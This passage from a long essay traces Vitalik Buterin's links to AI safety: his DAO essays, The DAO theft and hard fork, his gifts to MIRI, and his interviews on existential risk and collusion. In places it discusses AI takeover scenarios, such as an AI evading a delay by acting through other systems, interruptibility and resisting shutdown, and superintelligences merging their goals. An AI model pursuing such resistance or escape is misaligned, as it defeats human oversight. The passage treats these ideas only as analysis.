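Under Buterin's scheme, organizations open their code so that others will trust them, and those that stay closed lose business. That threat doesn't work for public goods such as clean air, because nobody can exclude free riders from them. One of Buterin's examples was a factory owner who saves $1,000 by dumping waste in a river. The pollution costs the owner $10 in medical bills, but it also costs 100,000 other people $10 each. Buterin conceded that his scheme probably wouldn't work in such cases and recommended it for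 problems in which one side knows more than the other, as in much of modern finance. Protection from a runaway AI is also a public good. A reckless developer would benefit from the care taken by other projects even without joining them, so the scheme gives it little reason to join.

Buterin opens the essay by warning that it contains "crazy ideas" and that describing one doesn't mean he thinks it is more likely than not to be correct.

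### Readers' replies on LessWrong

A reader shared the essay on LessWrong, where it drew only ten comments. The first warned of a danger Buterin hadn't mentioned, that an advanced DAO might be a plausible candidate for an uncontrolled seed AI, a program that starts small and then improves itself. The commenter suggested that Yudkowsky and his colleagues therefore might not share Buterin's enthusiasm for combining the two subjects.

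Another reader thought this far-fetched, because blockchains are slow and DAOs would make decisions by voting or betting markets, much as existing organizations could, and nobody expects a bank to become superintelligent. The reply was that a DAO could buy advice from fast computers elsewhere and use mathematical proofs to check it with little computation. It could also buy, sell and build things without a human owner. The person who made this argument didn't claim that DAOs were dangerous, and was more optimistic about AI than MIRI was. Even so, the reply showed that public code gives only limited control, since a DAO's rules can restrict what it does with its own money but not how intelligent the programs advising it are.

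A week after the essay, Buterin showed that a promise in code could also wreck cooperation, describing an attack on systems that pay participants for agreeing with the majority. A LessWrong post, *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, turned the attack into a game for 99 players. Each player gets 10 points for siding with the majority, and everyone loses 1 point if the majority defects, so everyone cooperates. An attacker then makes an unbreakable promise to pay 11 points to each defector, but only if most players cooperate. A player now expects to earn more by defecting, whether the others cooperate (11 points instead of 10) or defect (9 instead of −1). If all the players follow this reasoning, the attack succeeds and the attacker pays nothing.

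One reader found an exception. If the other 98 players split evenly, the last one decides the result and does better by cooperating. Someone, apparently Buterin, replied that such an exact balance was unrealistic because large groups of real people are too confused and unpredictable to keep to it. Another reader thought superrational players would see through the trick, but added that superrationality works best between copies of the same program. In real life people have only a vague idea of how others reason.

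### Simple rules for smart agents

The second essay, *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*, came out on 4 July 2016. Buterin had noticed that people from the AI-risk world, including Tallinn and the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, were taking an interest in blockchains. Tallinn had proposed studying them as a way to solve global coordination problems, and Merkle wanted to build a democracy as a DAO. Buterin asked whether the two fields had something in common or whether computer enthusiasts were just moving from one subject they liked to the next.

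Buterin decided that blockchain design and AI safety face the same basic problem. Each tries to control something complex, smart and unpredictable with something simple and dumb that is hard to change later. In AI safety, the simple thing is the goal the designers write down. A superintelligent machine told to cure cancer might find that the most reliable method is to kill everyone first. If the designers forbid killing, it might freeze everyone instead. Merkle's democracy would have a similar difficulty, because it needs a measure of success that rises with the things people want, falls as existential risks grow, and is simple enough to calculate without a political fight over the figures.

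In cryptoeconomics, the simple thing is the algorithm that runs a network. It must reward the people who maintain the blockchain for agreeing on one honest history, though they are free to lie, bribe or collude in ways its designers didn't foresee. Buterin described AI safety as agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics as agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150. The numbers are a joke, but they illustrate his point that whoever writes the rules will be less inventive than whoever looks for ways around them.

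### The failure of The DAO

Buterin had a recent example of this. Seventeen days earlier, a thief had stolen much of the ether held by The DAO. Slock.it, a German start-up, had created The DAO as an investment fund whose members would vote on which projects to back. It launched on 30 April 2016 and raised about $150 million, according to Cryptonomy's *The DAO Hack* (2018). According to bad.technology's *The DAO Hack*, 11,000 investors put in 12.7 million ether, or 14 percent of all ether in existence.

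Members who disagreed with the majority could use a function in the code to split off and move their share into a new "child" DAO. Osterrieder (2025) explains in a set of teaching slides that the designers meant this exit to protect minorities from permanent defeat. But the code sent members their money before it recorded the payment. On 17 June an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the last one was recorded, and took 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

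The computers on the network had run the code exactly as written. The programmers had intended one use of the split function, but their code allowed another. Buterin compared this gap between intention and result to the machine that cures cancer by killing the patients. The AI Incident Database, a collection of cases in which AI systems did harm, later included the theft, even though The DAO was an ordinary program that did not use machine learning.

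The theft also weakens the argument of his first essay. Anyone could have read The DAO's code, and thousands of investors' money depended on it, but the flaw remained. An honest member who trusted the program because it was public had misjudged it. A DAO can reward virtue only if people judge it accurately, which depends on how well they understand its code. In 2016 they didn't understand it well enough to protect $150 million.

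The stolen ether sat in a child DAO, whose rules delayed the attacker's withdrawal, so Ethereum's users had time to argue about what to do. They could let the theft stand, on the principle that the code was the only contract anyone had agreed to, or adopt a hard fork, a rule change that old software doesn't accept. The fork would move the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. According to Schneider's notes in Buterin's *Proof of Stake*, Buterin championed the fork, and most users followed him because they trusted him, though he had little formal power over the network.

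The fork took effect on 20 July, according to The Fraud Archive's *The DAO Hack*. Investors got back one ether for every hundred tokens, the price they had paid. A minority refused the change and kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

### What each field could lend the other

Between the theft and the fork, Buterin listed partial remedies that blockchain designers were trying and that AI researchers might study. One was to appoint curators with enough power to rescue a DAO under attack but too little to do it serious damage. He compared this to research on interruptibility, or how to let people stop an AI without giving it a reason to resist. The DAO already had curators, who approved the addresses that could receive its money, but their power did not cover the route the attacker took. As the finance professor Jayanth Varma points out, members could escape a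 curator by splitting off into a child DAO with a new one, and the attacker did this.

Another remedy was delay. Buterin thought the fork was possible only because The DAO's rules imposed a long wait before every action. A waiting period can help even if nobody has foreseen the particular flaw. His January 2025 sequel to the d/acc essay discussed a pause on computing hardware, another way to gain time. But a delay restrains only what happens in the system that imposes it. The thief had nowhere else to take the ether, but an AI waiting for permission in one system might already be acting through others.

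Formal verification uses one computer program to prove facts about another. A programmer could prove, for example, that an action will always take at least seven days, or that curators can vote to block it for 48 hours. Similar proofs might rule out simple bugs that make an AI assign an extremely high value to some absurd action. Buterin didn't expect anyone to prove that a program was honest, because no short formula captures everything people value. Someone also has to choose the right property to prove. Trying to prove that no member could withdraw more than one share would have exposed the flaw in The DAO, but proving that every withdrawal followed the code would not have.

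In return, AI safety could offer blockchain designers its work on superrationality. Buterin now described superrationality as committing to run source code that favors others who commit to run the same code. This is closer to Yudkowsky's decision theory than the earlier argument about honest faces. His example was the "values handshake", in which two agents replace their own goals with the average of the two.

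The idea comes from *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a short story that Scott Alexander reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017, when it was about five years old. In the story, a newly built superintelligence works out that it is almost certainly not the first in the universe, and that an older one would be stronger and would probably destroy it. It simulates this older rival to negotiate a surrender, and discovers that the rival had the same fear when it was new. Neither knows in advance which is stronger, so both gain from agreeing that the winner will protect the loser's goals. They might divide up space or agree on a common set of values. Each exchanges an even chance of losing everything for near certainty that its values will survive.

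A reader objected that this suits only minds that care less about each additional gain. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of a universe full of them to a guaranteed half. Alexander's later explanation, in *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), partly answers the objection because it weights the goals by each AI's strength. If a paperclip-making AI has a 60 percent chance of beating a thumbtack-making one, the two merge into a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a ratio of 60 to 40. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, the stronger side could expect 54 percent of the original resources from fighting and 60 percent from merging, and the weaker side 36 percent and 40 percent. Both therefore gain from merging, even if they value every paperclip or thumbtack equally.

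The merger still requires each side to know that the other has changed its goals. A person can't prove this, but an organization with public code might be able to. Buterin claimed that the handshake was no longer science fiction because DAOs governed by futarchy each have their goal written as a formula, which they could replace with the average of the two. He didn't discuss the difficulties. If one DAO works for longer lives and another for larger forests, they must first agree how many hectares are worth a year of life, which is the bargain they were trying to strike. Members who dislike the result can also copy the old code and start again without the other side.

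### Where the comparison breaks down

Ethereum's users could repair the damage because they were still there, could see what had happened, and had time to discuss it. The stolen property was also only an entry in a record they maintained together. An AI takeover would offer none of these advantages, and people who had lost control of the world couldn't vote to restore an earlier version of it. AI safety researchers can learn a good deal about errors from blockchain design, but its usual method of learning by failing and recovering isn't available when one error is fatal.

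The fork also made promises in code less reliable. In his first essay, Buterin had recommended DAOs because nobody inside them could depart from the published rules. The fork showed that enough people outside a DAO could override those rules. Many Ethereum users objected that the change violated the basic principles of a blockchain, according to the AI Incident Database. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* credits the episode with establishing Ethereum's "social layer", Buterin's term for the people who uphold the network and set its priorities. Buterin's analogy, which sets a dumb rule against smart agents, leaves out these people, who were smarter than the code and could correct it. In AI safety, nobody smarter than the machine would be available to make such corrections.

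The agents differ as well. Ethereum's users are human, so designers know roughly what they want and can do, and most will follow a rule if it pays better than breaking it. A machine far more intelligent than its makers might find strategies that no human attacker would think of, and fines and fees won't influence it unless its goals give it a use for money. Designers in cryptoeconomics take people's motives as they are and arrange payments around them, but AI designers have to create the motives, and if they get them wrong, there may be no payment that would help.

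The essay attracted little notice. In 2021 the entrepreneur Emerson Spartz reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling it important but little known. He offered $100 for any post that applied ideas from cryptocurrency to existential risk and won at least 25 upvotes, and he set up a chat group for people interested in both. On LessWrong, a commenter on the repost questioned the central comparison, arguing that AI designers need not rely on a simple rule they can never change. Another reader answered that the simple system in the comparison was humanity, which will look simple beside a superintelligence. That reading fits Buterin's IQ figures, in which humans try to control the machine, but it fits his remarks about inflexible rules less well, because people can change their minds.

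Other readers of the repost repeated the worry raised in response to the first essay. A program can't easily open a bank account, because banks ask for identity documents, but it can hold cryptocurrency, trade with it and hire people. One commenter saw this as a direct way to turn intelligence into financial power, but doubted that it mattered much, since a self-improving AI could probably break into ordinary banks too.

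### Decentralization in 2016

Buterin closed by naming decentralization as the most important thing AI researchers could learn from cryptocurrency. He recommended that different teams build the same parts of a system separately, so that the others would catch what one team had overlooked. This was an argument about catching errors rather than about power, a concern of his later work. If each of three teams has a 10 percent chance of missing a given flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. Teams that work from the same mistaken plan don't get this benefit. Every computer on the Ethereum network had validated the thief's withdrawals, because the error was in the instructions they shared.

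In the second essay, Buterin did not discuss who should own advanced AI, or whether many competing systems would be safer than one. The only plan he included for the whole world was a "world democracy DAO", meaning a project like Merkle's. He suggested that its builders look at new forms of futarchy that could stop a majority from colluding against everyone else. If such a body had final authority over the world's affairs, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and Buterin raised no objection to it in 2016.

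## Gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017 to 2021

In his 2016 essay, Buterin treated AI safety as a related field with problems like those in his own, and seventeen months later he gave it money. MIRI announced two gifts of ether from him, in December 2017 and May 2021. The gifts made him one of the largest donors in its history, although MIRI thought humanity's most likely way through the danger from AI was for one careful project to get ahead of all the others.

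### The two gifts

MIRI's December 2017 fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, according to its *Fundraising success* (2018). Near the end, Buterin gave ether worth $763,970, the largest donation of the month and about 30 percent of the total. MIRI would have passed its highest target, $1.25 million, without his gift. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists the gift at $764,970, so one figure is probably a typing error.

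In May 2021, the week he disposed of his meme coins, Buterin made a second, much larger gift to MIRI of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. MIRI's announcement, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, calls the gift a surprise and says he had already given over $1 million.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of people and organizations that have given at least $5,000 and agreed to be named, shows $5,411,216 for Buterin. The two announced gifts add up to $5,142,129, which is $269,087 less. Most or all of the difference must date from before the second gift, because subtracting that gift from the listed total leaves $1,033,057, in line with the "over $1 million" in the announcement. Buterin may have made smaller gifts that MIRI did not publicize. MIRI also counts matching funds, the money other donors add when someone gives, so part of the difference may have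 come from them. Probably none of it came from the main matching offer of December 2017, which reached its $300,000 limit within two weeks, before his ether arrived.

Buterin's total is the same in MIRI's lists of November 2021 and 30 April 2026, so MIRI lists no later gift under his name.

Buterin appears to have given MIRI less in 2017 than the $2.4 million that some accounts report. If he had given that much to the fundraiser, everyone else would have given only about $105,000, but Christian Calderon alone gave $367,575 in bitcoin. Most of the money could not have come earlier in the year either, because MIRI received only about $2.45 million in cryptocurrency from all its donors in 2017, and $1.01 million of that came from a donor other than Buterin.

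### Cryptocurrency and the other large donors

Cryptocurrency made up 66 percent of the December 2017 fundraiser, or about $1.65 million. That figure excludes the $1.01 million in ether that an anonymous donor gave MIRI in May. Over the whole year, cryptocurrency made up about 42 percent of the $5,849,500 MIRI raised. MIRI had relied on such gifts before Ethereum existed. In 2013, a third of its contributions came from one donation of Ripple's currency by Jed McCaleb, who had developed the Ripple system.

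This income rose and fell with the market. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the cryptocurrency share fell to 23 percent in 2018, and most of that was a single gift of $1.02 million from "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", based in Canada. Although Buterin grew up in Canada, MIRI lists this donor separately from him. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports $601,120 raised against a goal of $1 million. One possible reason it gives for the shortfall is that some donors were waiting for a better price for their ether.

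Buterin also helped MIRI in 2018 through a formula he had designed with the economists Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig. It divides matching money among charities partly by how many people give to each, so that a few rich donors count for less. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), a company called WeTrust put the formula into practice for the first time that November, with 18 nonprofits taking part. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, compared with 22 for the runner-up, and more than 91 percent of the matching money. It received only about $31,000 in all, but the result shows that a formula meant to reward broad support can also reward a small, well-organized following.

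The largest cryptocurrency gift came in 2021 from an anonymous investor, not Buterin. It consisted of 3,001 MKR, the voting tokens of MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a currency designed to hold a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed it to spend at most $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and released the remaining $5,592,829 in 2025. MIRI's 2021 announcement identifies the investor as the donor of the $1.01 million in 2017, but its *Transparency and Financials* page attributes the 2021 gift to the 2018 donor and lists the 2017 donor as a different person.

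The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show contributions of $25,771,321 for 2021. Buterin's ether and the MKR made up about 77 percent of that.

| Donor | Total by November 2021 | Total by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous Ethereum investor | about $16.6 million | about $16.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | $14,758,050 | $15,925,143 |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | $5,411,216 |
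| Survival and Flourishing Fund | not listed | $3,372,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,085,447 | $1,631,447 |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | $1,627,000 |

The first row combines the proceeds from the MKR with that donor's earlier gift, and the other rows come from MIRI's lists. By the end of 2021, Buterin had given more than three times as much as Thiel's foundation, once MIRI's largest donor.

Open Philanthropy's money did not come from cryptocurrency, though MIRI believed for a time that some of it did. When MIRI (2020) announced a two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy, it attributed $1.46 million to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Prosecutors later charged Delo, and Karnofsky added an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019) explaining that Open Philanthropy had never received any money from him and that its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz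 and Cari Tuna, had paid for everything.

### What MIRI planned in 2017

In its appeal for the December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) described both its research and how it thought the world might survive advanced AI. Its established program, agent foundations, asked how a reasoning machine could work at all when it is part of the world it reasons about. The program had four parts:

- Decision theory: how an agent should choose when it cannot treat itself as separate from its surroundings.
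- World-models: how an agent can form a picture of a world that is bigger than its own mind and contains that mind.
- Subsystem alignment: how to stop the parts of an AI from pursuing goals of their own.
- Robust delegation: how to hand a task to another agent, such as an AI or its successor, and trust it to do what was intended.

The first part was close to Buterin's interests. MIRI's main public result in decision theory in 2018 was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players can read each other's code, but the effort of working out what it will do reduces their payoff. Buterin's 2015 essay relied on organizations reading one another's code but left out this penalty. Scott Garrabrant, who led the research, rated the year's public progress in decision theory 2 out of 5.

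MIRI also wanted to start new lines of research that needed programmers as well as mathematicians. It hoped to hire about ten researchers in two years, mostly software engineers, and warned donors that most of the experiments would fail.

To explain how this might help, MIRI started from a good future and asked at each stage what would most likely have come before it. In order of time, its eight steps were:

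1. Leading developers choose approaches to AI that people can understand and align, meaning that they can make the system reliably pursue what its makers intend.
2. One careful project gains a technical lead big enough to spend time on safety, and its developers know what each part of their system is doing.
3. The project builds a general AI that is aligned and has no more ability than the job requires.
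4. The AI does a small number of scientific and engineering tasks.
5. These tasks produce a technology that can reduce the risk.
6. The technology ends what MIRI called the "acute risk period", when somebody could cause an existential catastrophe with AI at any time.
7. A stable period follows, in which people gain the knowledge and judgment they need.
8. Humanity decides what kind of future it wants.

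The middle steps describe a pivotal act in more cautious language. One project, perhaps with several AI systems, would stabilize the world on everybody's behalf. MIRI thought this project could be anything from a small start-up to a large collaboration among many countries. It did not want the project to choose humanity's future, and warned that anyone who rushed to impose one idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

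MIRI did not name the technology in step 5 or explain who would control it. Whoever holds it might have to keep stopping others for years, like a group that had burned the world's GPUs. MIRI's safeguards concerned the character of the project, which should have "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good". According to a reply on MIRI's behalf in a discussion of *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, the first phrase meant that everyone in command should understand how dangerous the work is, and that managers without technical knowledge should be unable to interfere if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abandon the project. The second phrase included moral humility. These rules would restrain a reckless manager but give outsiders no way to restrain the technical leaders. Outsiders would have to trust those leaders, and Buterin had called that kind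 of trust naive in 2014.

The steps described the course of events MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well. They were not a plan for MIRI itself, which wasn't trying to build a general AI, though its work was meant to help with the first step. It thought other routes were less likely but still worth some of the world's resources, and it did not believe that any existing project met its conditions. MIRI had promised more detail, and a reader of the discussion asked whether it still meant to publish any. The reply was that it did, but that some of the topics were sensitive and its staff had repeatedly failed to find wording they felt comfortable publishing. The reader still had to ask which technologies might end the risk and what the other routes were.

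### What the money paid for

Because MIRI received so much money in 2017, it spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, up from about $2.1 million the year before and more than the $2.8 million it had planned. Most of the extra money went into recruitment. MIRI held eight workshops to introduce programmers to AI risk and spent about $170,000 on nine research interns. It also spent about $300,000 securing and renovating a larger office in Berkeley, and gave raises to some employees who had been earning well below market rates. By the end of 2018 it had added three researchers. MIRI announced no special purpose for Buterin's ether, so outsiders can't trace his donation to any one of these expenses.

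The 2021 gifts lasted longer. Between 2022 and 2024, MIRI spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in new contributions, according to its filings on ProPublica. Savings, mainly from the 2021 gifts, covered most of the gap, and MIRI's net assets fell from $29.6 million to $15.2 million. Buterin's second gift could cover about eight months of MIRI's spending at the 2021 rate.

By then MIRI was doing different work. A January 2026 version of the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records new leadership in 2023 and a research team on the technical side of AI governance in 2024. Yudkowsky was also campaigning publicly in 2023 for a halt to advanced AI development. MIRI still attracts cryptocurrency money and lists another anonymous Ethereum investor among its largest donors for 2026.

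### What the gifts reveal about Buterin's beliefs

Paying for research is stronger evidence of concern than joking about Skynet, but people can support an organization without sharing its views. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and kept the grant small partly because a large one might look like an endorsement. A year later it promised $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* that, since the first grant, a respected machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on how a machine can reason about mathematical facts it has not proved. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical overall, but it now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because nobody else was doing anything like it. An individual donor reasoned similarly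 in *Why I’m donating to MIRI this year*, writing, "Overall I do not fully endorse MIRI’s work."

Buterin could have made the same kind of bet. His gifts make it likely that he considered the danger real and MIRI's staff competent enough to work on it. They are much weaker evidence that he accepted the eight steps. He could easily have read the steps, since they appeared in the appeal for the fundraiser he gave to. But a donor could have doubted that one project should stabilize the world and still wanted better mathematics of decision-making.

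MIRI quoted no reason from Buterin when it announced either gift. His nearest known remark dates from 2019, between the two gifts, when he told Wiblin and Harris how hard he found it to judge such projects. MIRI had become harder to judge in 2018, when it adopted a policy of keeping its research private unless it had a reason to publish. Several donors complained that they now had too little information to judge its work. Unless Buterin had private information, he relied more on trust in the people at MIRI than on results he could check when he made his second, larger gift.

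Persuasion may also have influenced the timing of that gift. In *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter recalled that several people from investment groups linked to LessWrong and effective altruism had tried to reach Buterin, directly and through people closer to him. He made his donations less than two days after they began discussing it online. The commenter did not know whether they had influenced him, and nothing in the account shows that they asked for money for MIRI. GiveWell received about twelve times as much ether as MIRI did.

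## Interviews and essays on effective altruism and coordination, 2017 to 2022

Buterin came closest to explaining his gifts to MIRI in a three-hour interview that Wiblin and Harris published for 80,000 Hours in September 2019. In April 2019 and September 2020, he published essays on how people who cooperate can harm everyone else. Neither essay mentions AI, but the reasons they give for fearing concentrated power also apply to AI.

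### What Buterin thought of AI risk

Buterin called the basic argument for worrying about superintelligent AI "plausible enough to be concerned about". He was glad that a small group was already studying the problem, because he expected many more people to worry about it later, and they could build on the group's work.

Buterin gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. On existential risk as a whole, he said the chance that humanity would blow itself up before the singularity (the point at which AI leaves human intelligence behind) could be 1, 10 or 65 percent, and asked Robert Wiblin for an answer. Wiblin said more than 10 percent and less than 90, and Buterin replied, "That seems about right." Asked how soon general AI might arrive, he suggested only a way to guess, which was to compare the progress computers had made in twenty years, from winning at chess to winning at Go and recognizing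 images, with the progress still needed to reach human intelligence.

Wiblin then described two schools of AI safety research. MIRI and others expected general AI to differ a good deal from existing machine learning, and worked on the theory of giving it the right goals. Other researchers tried to make existing systems safer. Buterin wanted both kinds of research. He pointed out that theorists often assumed an AI would have a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. But developers might just keep improving GPT-2, OpenAI's text-predicting program of that year, until it predicted people well enough to act like a person, and then did a bit better. This was a good objection to the research he was paying for, and it supports the view that he gave to MIRI without accepting all its assumptions. He called himself "hardcore" about hedging between approaches, but MIRI was the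 only AI-risk organization he had funded.

He also returned to the comparison from his 2016 essay, now calling AI safety a harder problem than blockchain design. A blockchain designer has to manage many agents, while AI researchers might face a single one that could act faster and be harder to stop. He thought that setting smart agents against each other and letting competition produce good results might work in both fields. That method needs several agents of similar strength, so it would not work in the single-agent case he had just described.

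Buterin said he could imagine working on AI safety one day, but thought he would need a long time to contribute much to it. He distinguished between the most important problem in the world and the one that suited his skills. When Wiblin asked which field a newcomer should choose, Buterin said it depended on the person, but added that the benefits of blockchains wouldn't matter "if the world gets blown up by an AI".

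### A world government or life outside cities

Buterin thought the public greatly overrated nuclear war as a threat to humanity's future. He expected it to kill about a billion people, probably more of them through broken supply chains than through explosions, and expected the survivors to recover within a couple of decades. He thought people already knew how to warm the planet if a nuclear winter came. Wiblin asked whether one disaster might lead to another until civilization collapsed. Buterin answered that he had learned from cryptocurrency price charts that people in a slump overestimate how long it will last. This is weak evidence, since many currencies never recovered and there is no example of a modern civilization trying to recover from collapse.

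Biological weapons worried Buterin more than nuclear weapons because they could become much cheaper. He expected a nuclear weapon to keep costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more for a long time, but thought people might eventually be able to print a pathogen at home. If that danger became severe enough, he saw only two stable outcomes. Either a "totalitarian world government" would inspect the supply chains of all sufficiently advanced technology, or people would stop living in cities.

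The first outcome is close to the surveillance and global governance that Bostrom considered in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Buterin accepted that a technology could force such a choice on humanity, but he looked for an alternative that put nobody in charge. He had once calculated that spreading 7.6 billion people evenly over 150 million square kilometers of land would put 51 people on each square kilometer. At that density, he said, nuclear bombs would be a less cost-efficient way to kill people than "hiring samurais to run around with swords".

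The joke holds up fairly well. Suppose a bomb costs $100 million and kills everyone within an area of 100 square kilometers. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometer, it kills a million people at $100 each. If everyone is spread evenly over the world's land, it kills 5,100 people at almost $20,000 each, and an attacker would need 1.5 million bombs to cover all of it. But Buterin's land area includes deserts and Antarctica, so people couldn't be spread that evenly.

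Disease is a harder case, and Buterin admitted that insects might carry an engineered germ everywhere, even across oceans. Wiblin doubted that people would give up the economic rewards of cities. Buterin replied that they would have a private reason to leave, and that remote work and self-driving buses would make living farther apart easier. By his figures, the driver accounts for 60 percent of the cost of running a bus. He had talked with other people about living farther apart, but never as a way to reduce existential risk. He also did not suggest it as a defense against AI, which could reach people through computer networks wherever they lived.

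### Paying today's researchers with tomorrow's money

Wiblin asked what else Buterin's field could do for the long-term future. Buterin suggested a way to pay for work whose value most people don't yet recognize. People who did such work would receive a token proving they had done it, which they could sell immediately to an investor. In 20 or 50 years, a government that had come to value the work would buy the tokens. His examples were AI research and cutting carbon emissions. He didn't specify AI safety, though the conversation was about existential risk.

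Buterin hoped that enlightened governments would pay for work already done because they would follow functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. A government that reasons this way treats its choice as one that people in the past were trying to predict. Some researchers in 2019 will do the work if they expect the government to pay for it later, but not if they expect it to keep its money. A government that wants people to have done the work therefore has a reason to be the kind that pays. It would also have an ordinary motive, since honoring old tokens encourages people to trust new ones.

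The long wait would make the tokens cheap. Suppose investors see a 20 percent chance that a government will pay $1 million for a token in 30 years. The expected payment is $200,000, but an investor who wants a 5 percent annual return would offer only about $46,000 today.

A further problem with tokens for AI-risk research is that they can pay out only if humanity survives. Even then, somebody must decide whether a particular piece of research helped, which a blockchain can't do. Buterin had said earlier in the interview that a blockchain can't determine whether it is 10 or 20 degrees in Toronto. He was also skeptical of people who attached "magical properties" to unorthodox decision theories, and denied that the right mindset would make public-goods problems disappear, although his scheme depends on future governments having much the same mindset.

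The AI-risk literature had made Buterin more cautious about futarchy, another of his favorite ideas, in which betting markets choose policies. In 2015 he had used a futarchy that maximizes the average human lifespan as an example of an organization whose goal anyone could read. In 2019 he said he hadn't appreciated how hard it is to choose the goal. Someone could propose killing everybody who was likely to die young, and the betting market would favor the plan because it raised the average. In a group of ten where eight people can expect to live to 80 and two to 50, killing those two raises the average from 74 to 80. Buterin said that anyone who talks to AI researchers knows how badly a powerful optimizer can behave when its objective is wrong. He now preferred to use betting markets where another trusted process could settle the answer, for example on whether an online account belonged to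 a real person.

### Effective altruism

Wiblin defined longtermism as the view that the most important moral effects of our actions will occur more than a hundred years from now, and that people give those effects too little weight. Buterin supported it. He said that people already do little for strangers on the other side of the world, and that helping those who don't exist yet comes even less naturally. But he described himself as a pluralist who looked for actions that seemed good from many points of view, with utilitarian values a large part of the mix. He was not convinced that economic growth should come first, though he thought even a small increase in growth could make a great difference over a century.

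Buterin liked effective altruists because they cared about people beyond their own tribe, tried to find out which problems mattered most, and had made charity seem cool to "computer geeks". He criticized the movement for reaching few wealthy people outside the technology industry and the San Francisco area, and for not having decided what to do about politics. Campaigners can influence government budgets far larger than any donor's fortune, but rival campaigns may cancel each other out or just promote their members' biases. Buterin saw advantages in staying out of politics but thought the movement could do more there. Wiblin answered that 80,000 Hours already encouraged people to pursue careers in policy.

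Buterin named four main recipients of his money: the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly, the SENS Research Foundation and MIRI. GiveDirectly gives cash to poor people, and SENS works on extending life. This list fits his pluralism better than it fits a belief that AI outweighs every other cause. He considered poverty relief safer than research but likely to achieve less for the same money, and noted that even MIRI "has its fair share of critics".

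He also tried to spread these ideas within cryptocurrency. Ethereum's conferences had hosted workshops with people working on AI safety and a talk by Aubrey de Grey on life extension. On Peepeth, a social network built on Ethereum, users who gave $25 to fight malaria received a badge for their profile, and nearly every user had one when Buterin last looked. He was puzzled by rich investors who kept their money when they could donate it and know they had saved 250 lives.

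In 2022 he gave another interview, *Vitalik on science, his philanthropy and effective altruism*, which covered pandemic prevention, longevity and existential risk reduction. The interviewer's notes name some of the projects he had supported, including the SENS Research Foundation, the Arc Institute, Impetus Grants and his own pandemic fund, Balvi. None of the projects named works mainly on AI. The notes mention AI as one possible "curveball", alongside pandemics, nuclear weapons and war. Asked for his favorite resource, Buterin recommended 80,000 Hours.

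### How cooperation can do harm

By then, Buterin had spent several years studying how people cheat systems meant to reward cooperation. In *On Collusion* (2019), he imagined a writer whose posts help 10,000 people a little. No reader gains enough to pay much, so a fund might let each reader send the writer a dollar while paying far less than that themselves. An attacker could then bribe 10,000 users one cent each to send their dollars to him, and collect $10,000 for $100. He could also create 10,000 fake readers. Any system that helps scattered people act together also makes it easier for an already organized group to drain its funds.

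This had happened on a small scale with the matching formula through which MIRI received money in 2018. Buterin told Wiblin that when programmers used the formula to distribute about $50,000 every couple of months, one company's employees donated to their employer and drew a large part of the subsidy.

In *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020), Buterin called coordination one of the most powerful forces in the universe, since it lets people overthrow a dictator or limit global warming. He argued that the world would be far better if everyone cooperated with everyone than if each person acted alone, but that cooperation among only some people can make things worse. Soldiers who sacrifice themselves for an aggressive country cooperate with their fellow citizens against the people they invade, and companies that agree to raise prices cooperate against their customers. Buterin called all such harmful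 coordination "collusion", and saw the main difficulty as "group versus broader group" rather than the individual against the group.

His mathematical example is the majority game, in which any group of more than half the players can seize a fixed reward and divide it as they like. Both essays give the same three-player sequence, shown here with a $300 reward.

| Round | A | B | C | Who changed the division |
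|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 | starting point |
| 2 | $150 | $150 | $0 | A and B |
| 3 | $200 | $0 | $100 | A and C |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $200 | B and C |

In each round, two players gain by joining forces against the third. No division of the $300 reward is stable. Any pair receiving less than $300 between them would take the whole reward and share it, so a stable division would have to give each of the three pairs at least $300, for a total of at least $900. But each player belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' totals always add up to twice the reward, or $600. Buterin thought this explained much of why politics may have no final settlement, and found it more useful than Arrow's theorem, which proves that no ranked voting system can have every desirable property.

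The majority game only redistributes money, but collusion can also destroy value, as in Buterin's example of vote selling. Suppose a policy would cost each of 1,000 voters $100, and each thinks there is a 1 percent chance that their vote will decide the result. Voting against it is then worth $1 to each voter, so a $2 bribe is enough to change their vote. For $1,002, somebody can buy the 501 votes needed to pass a policy that costs the public $100,000.

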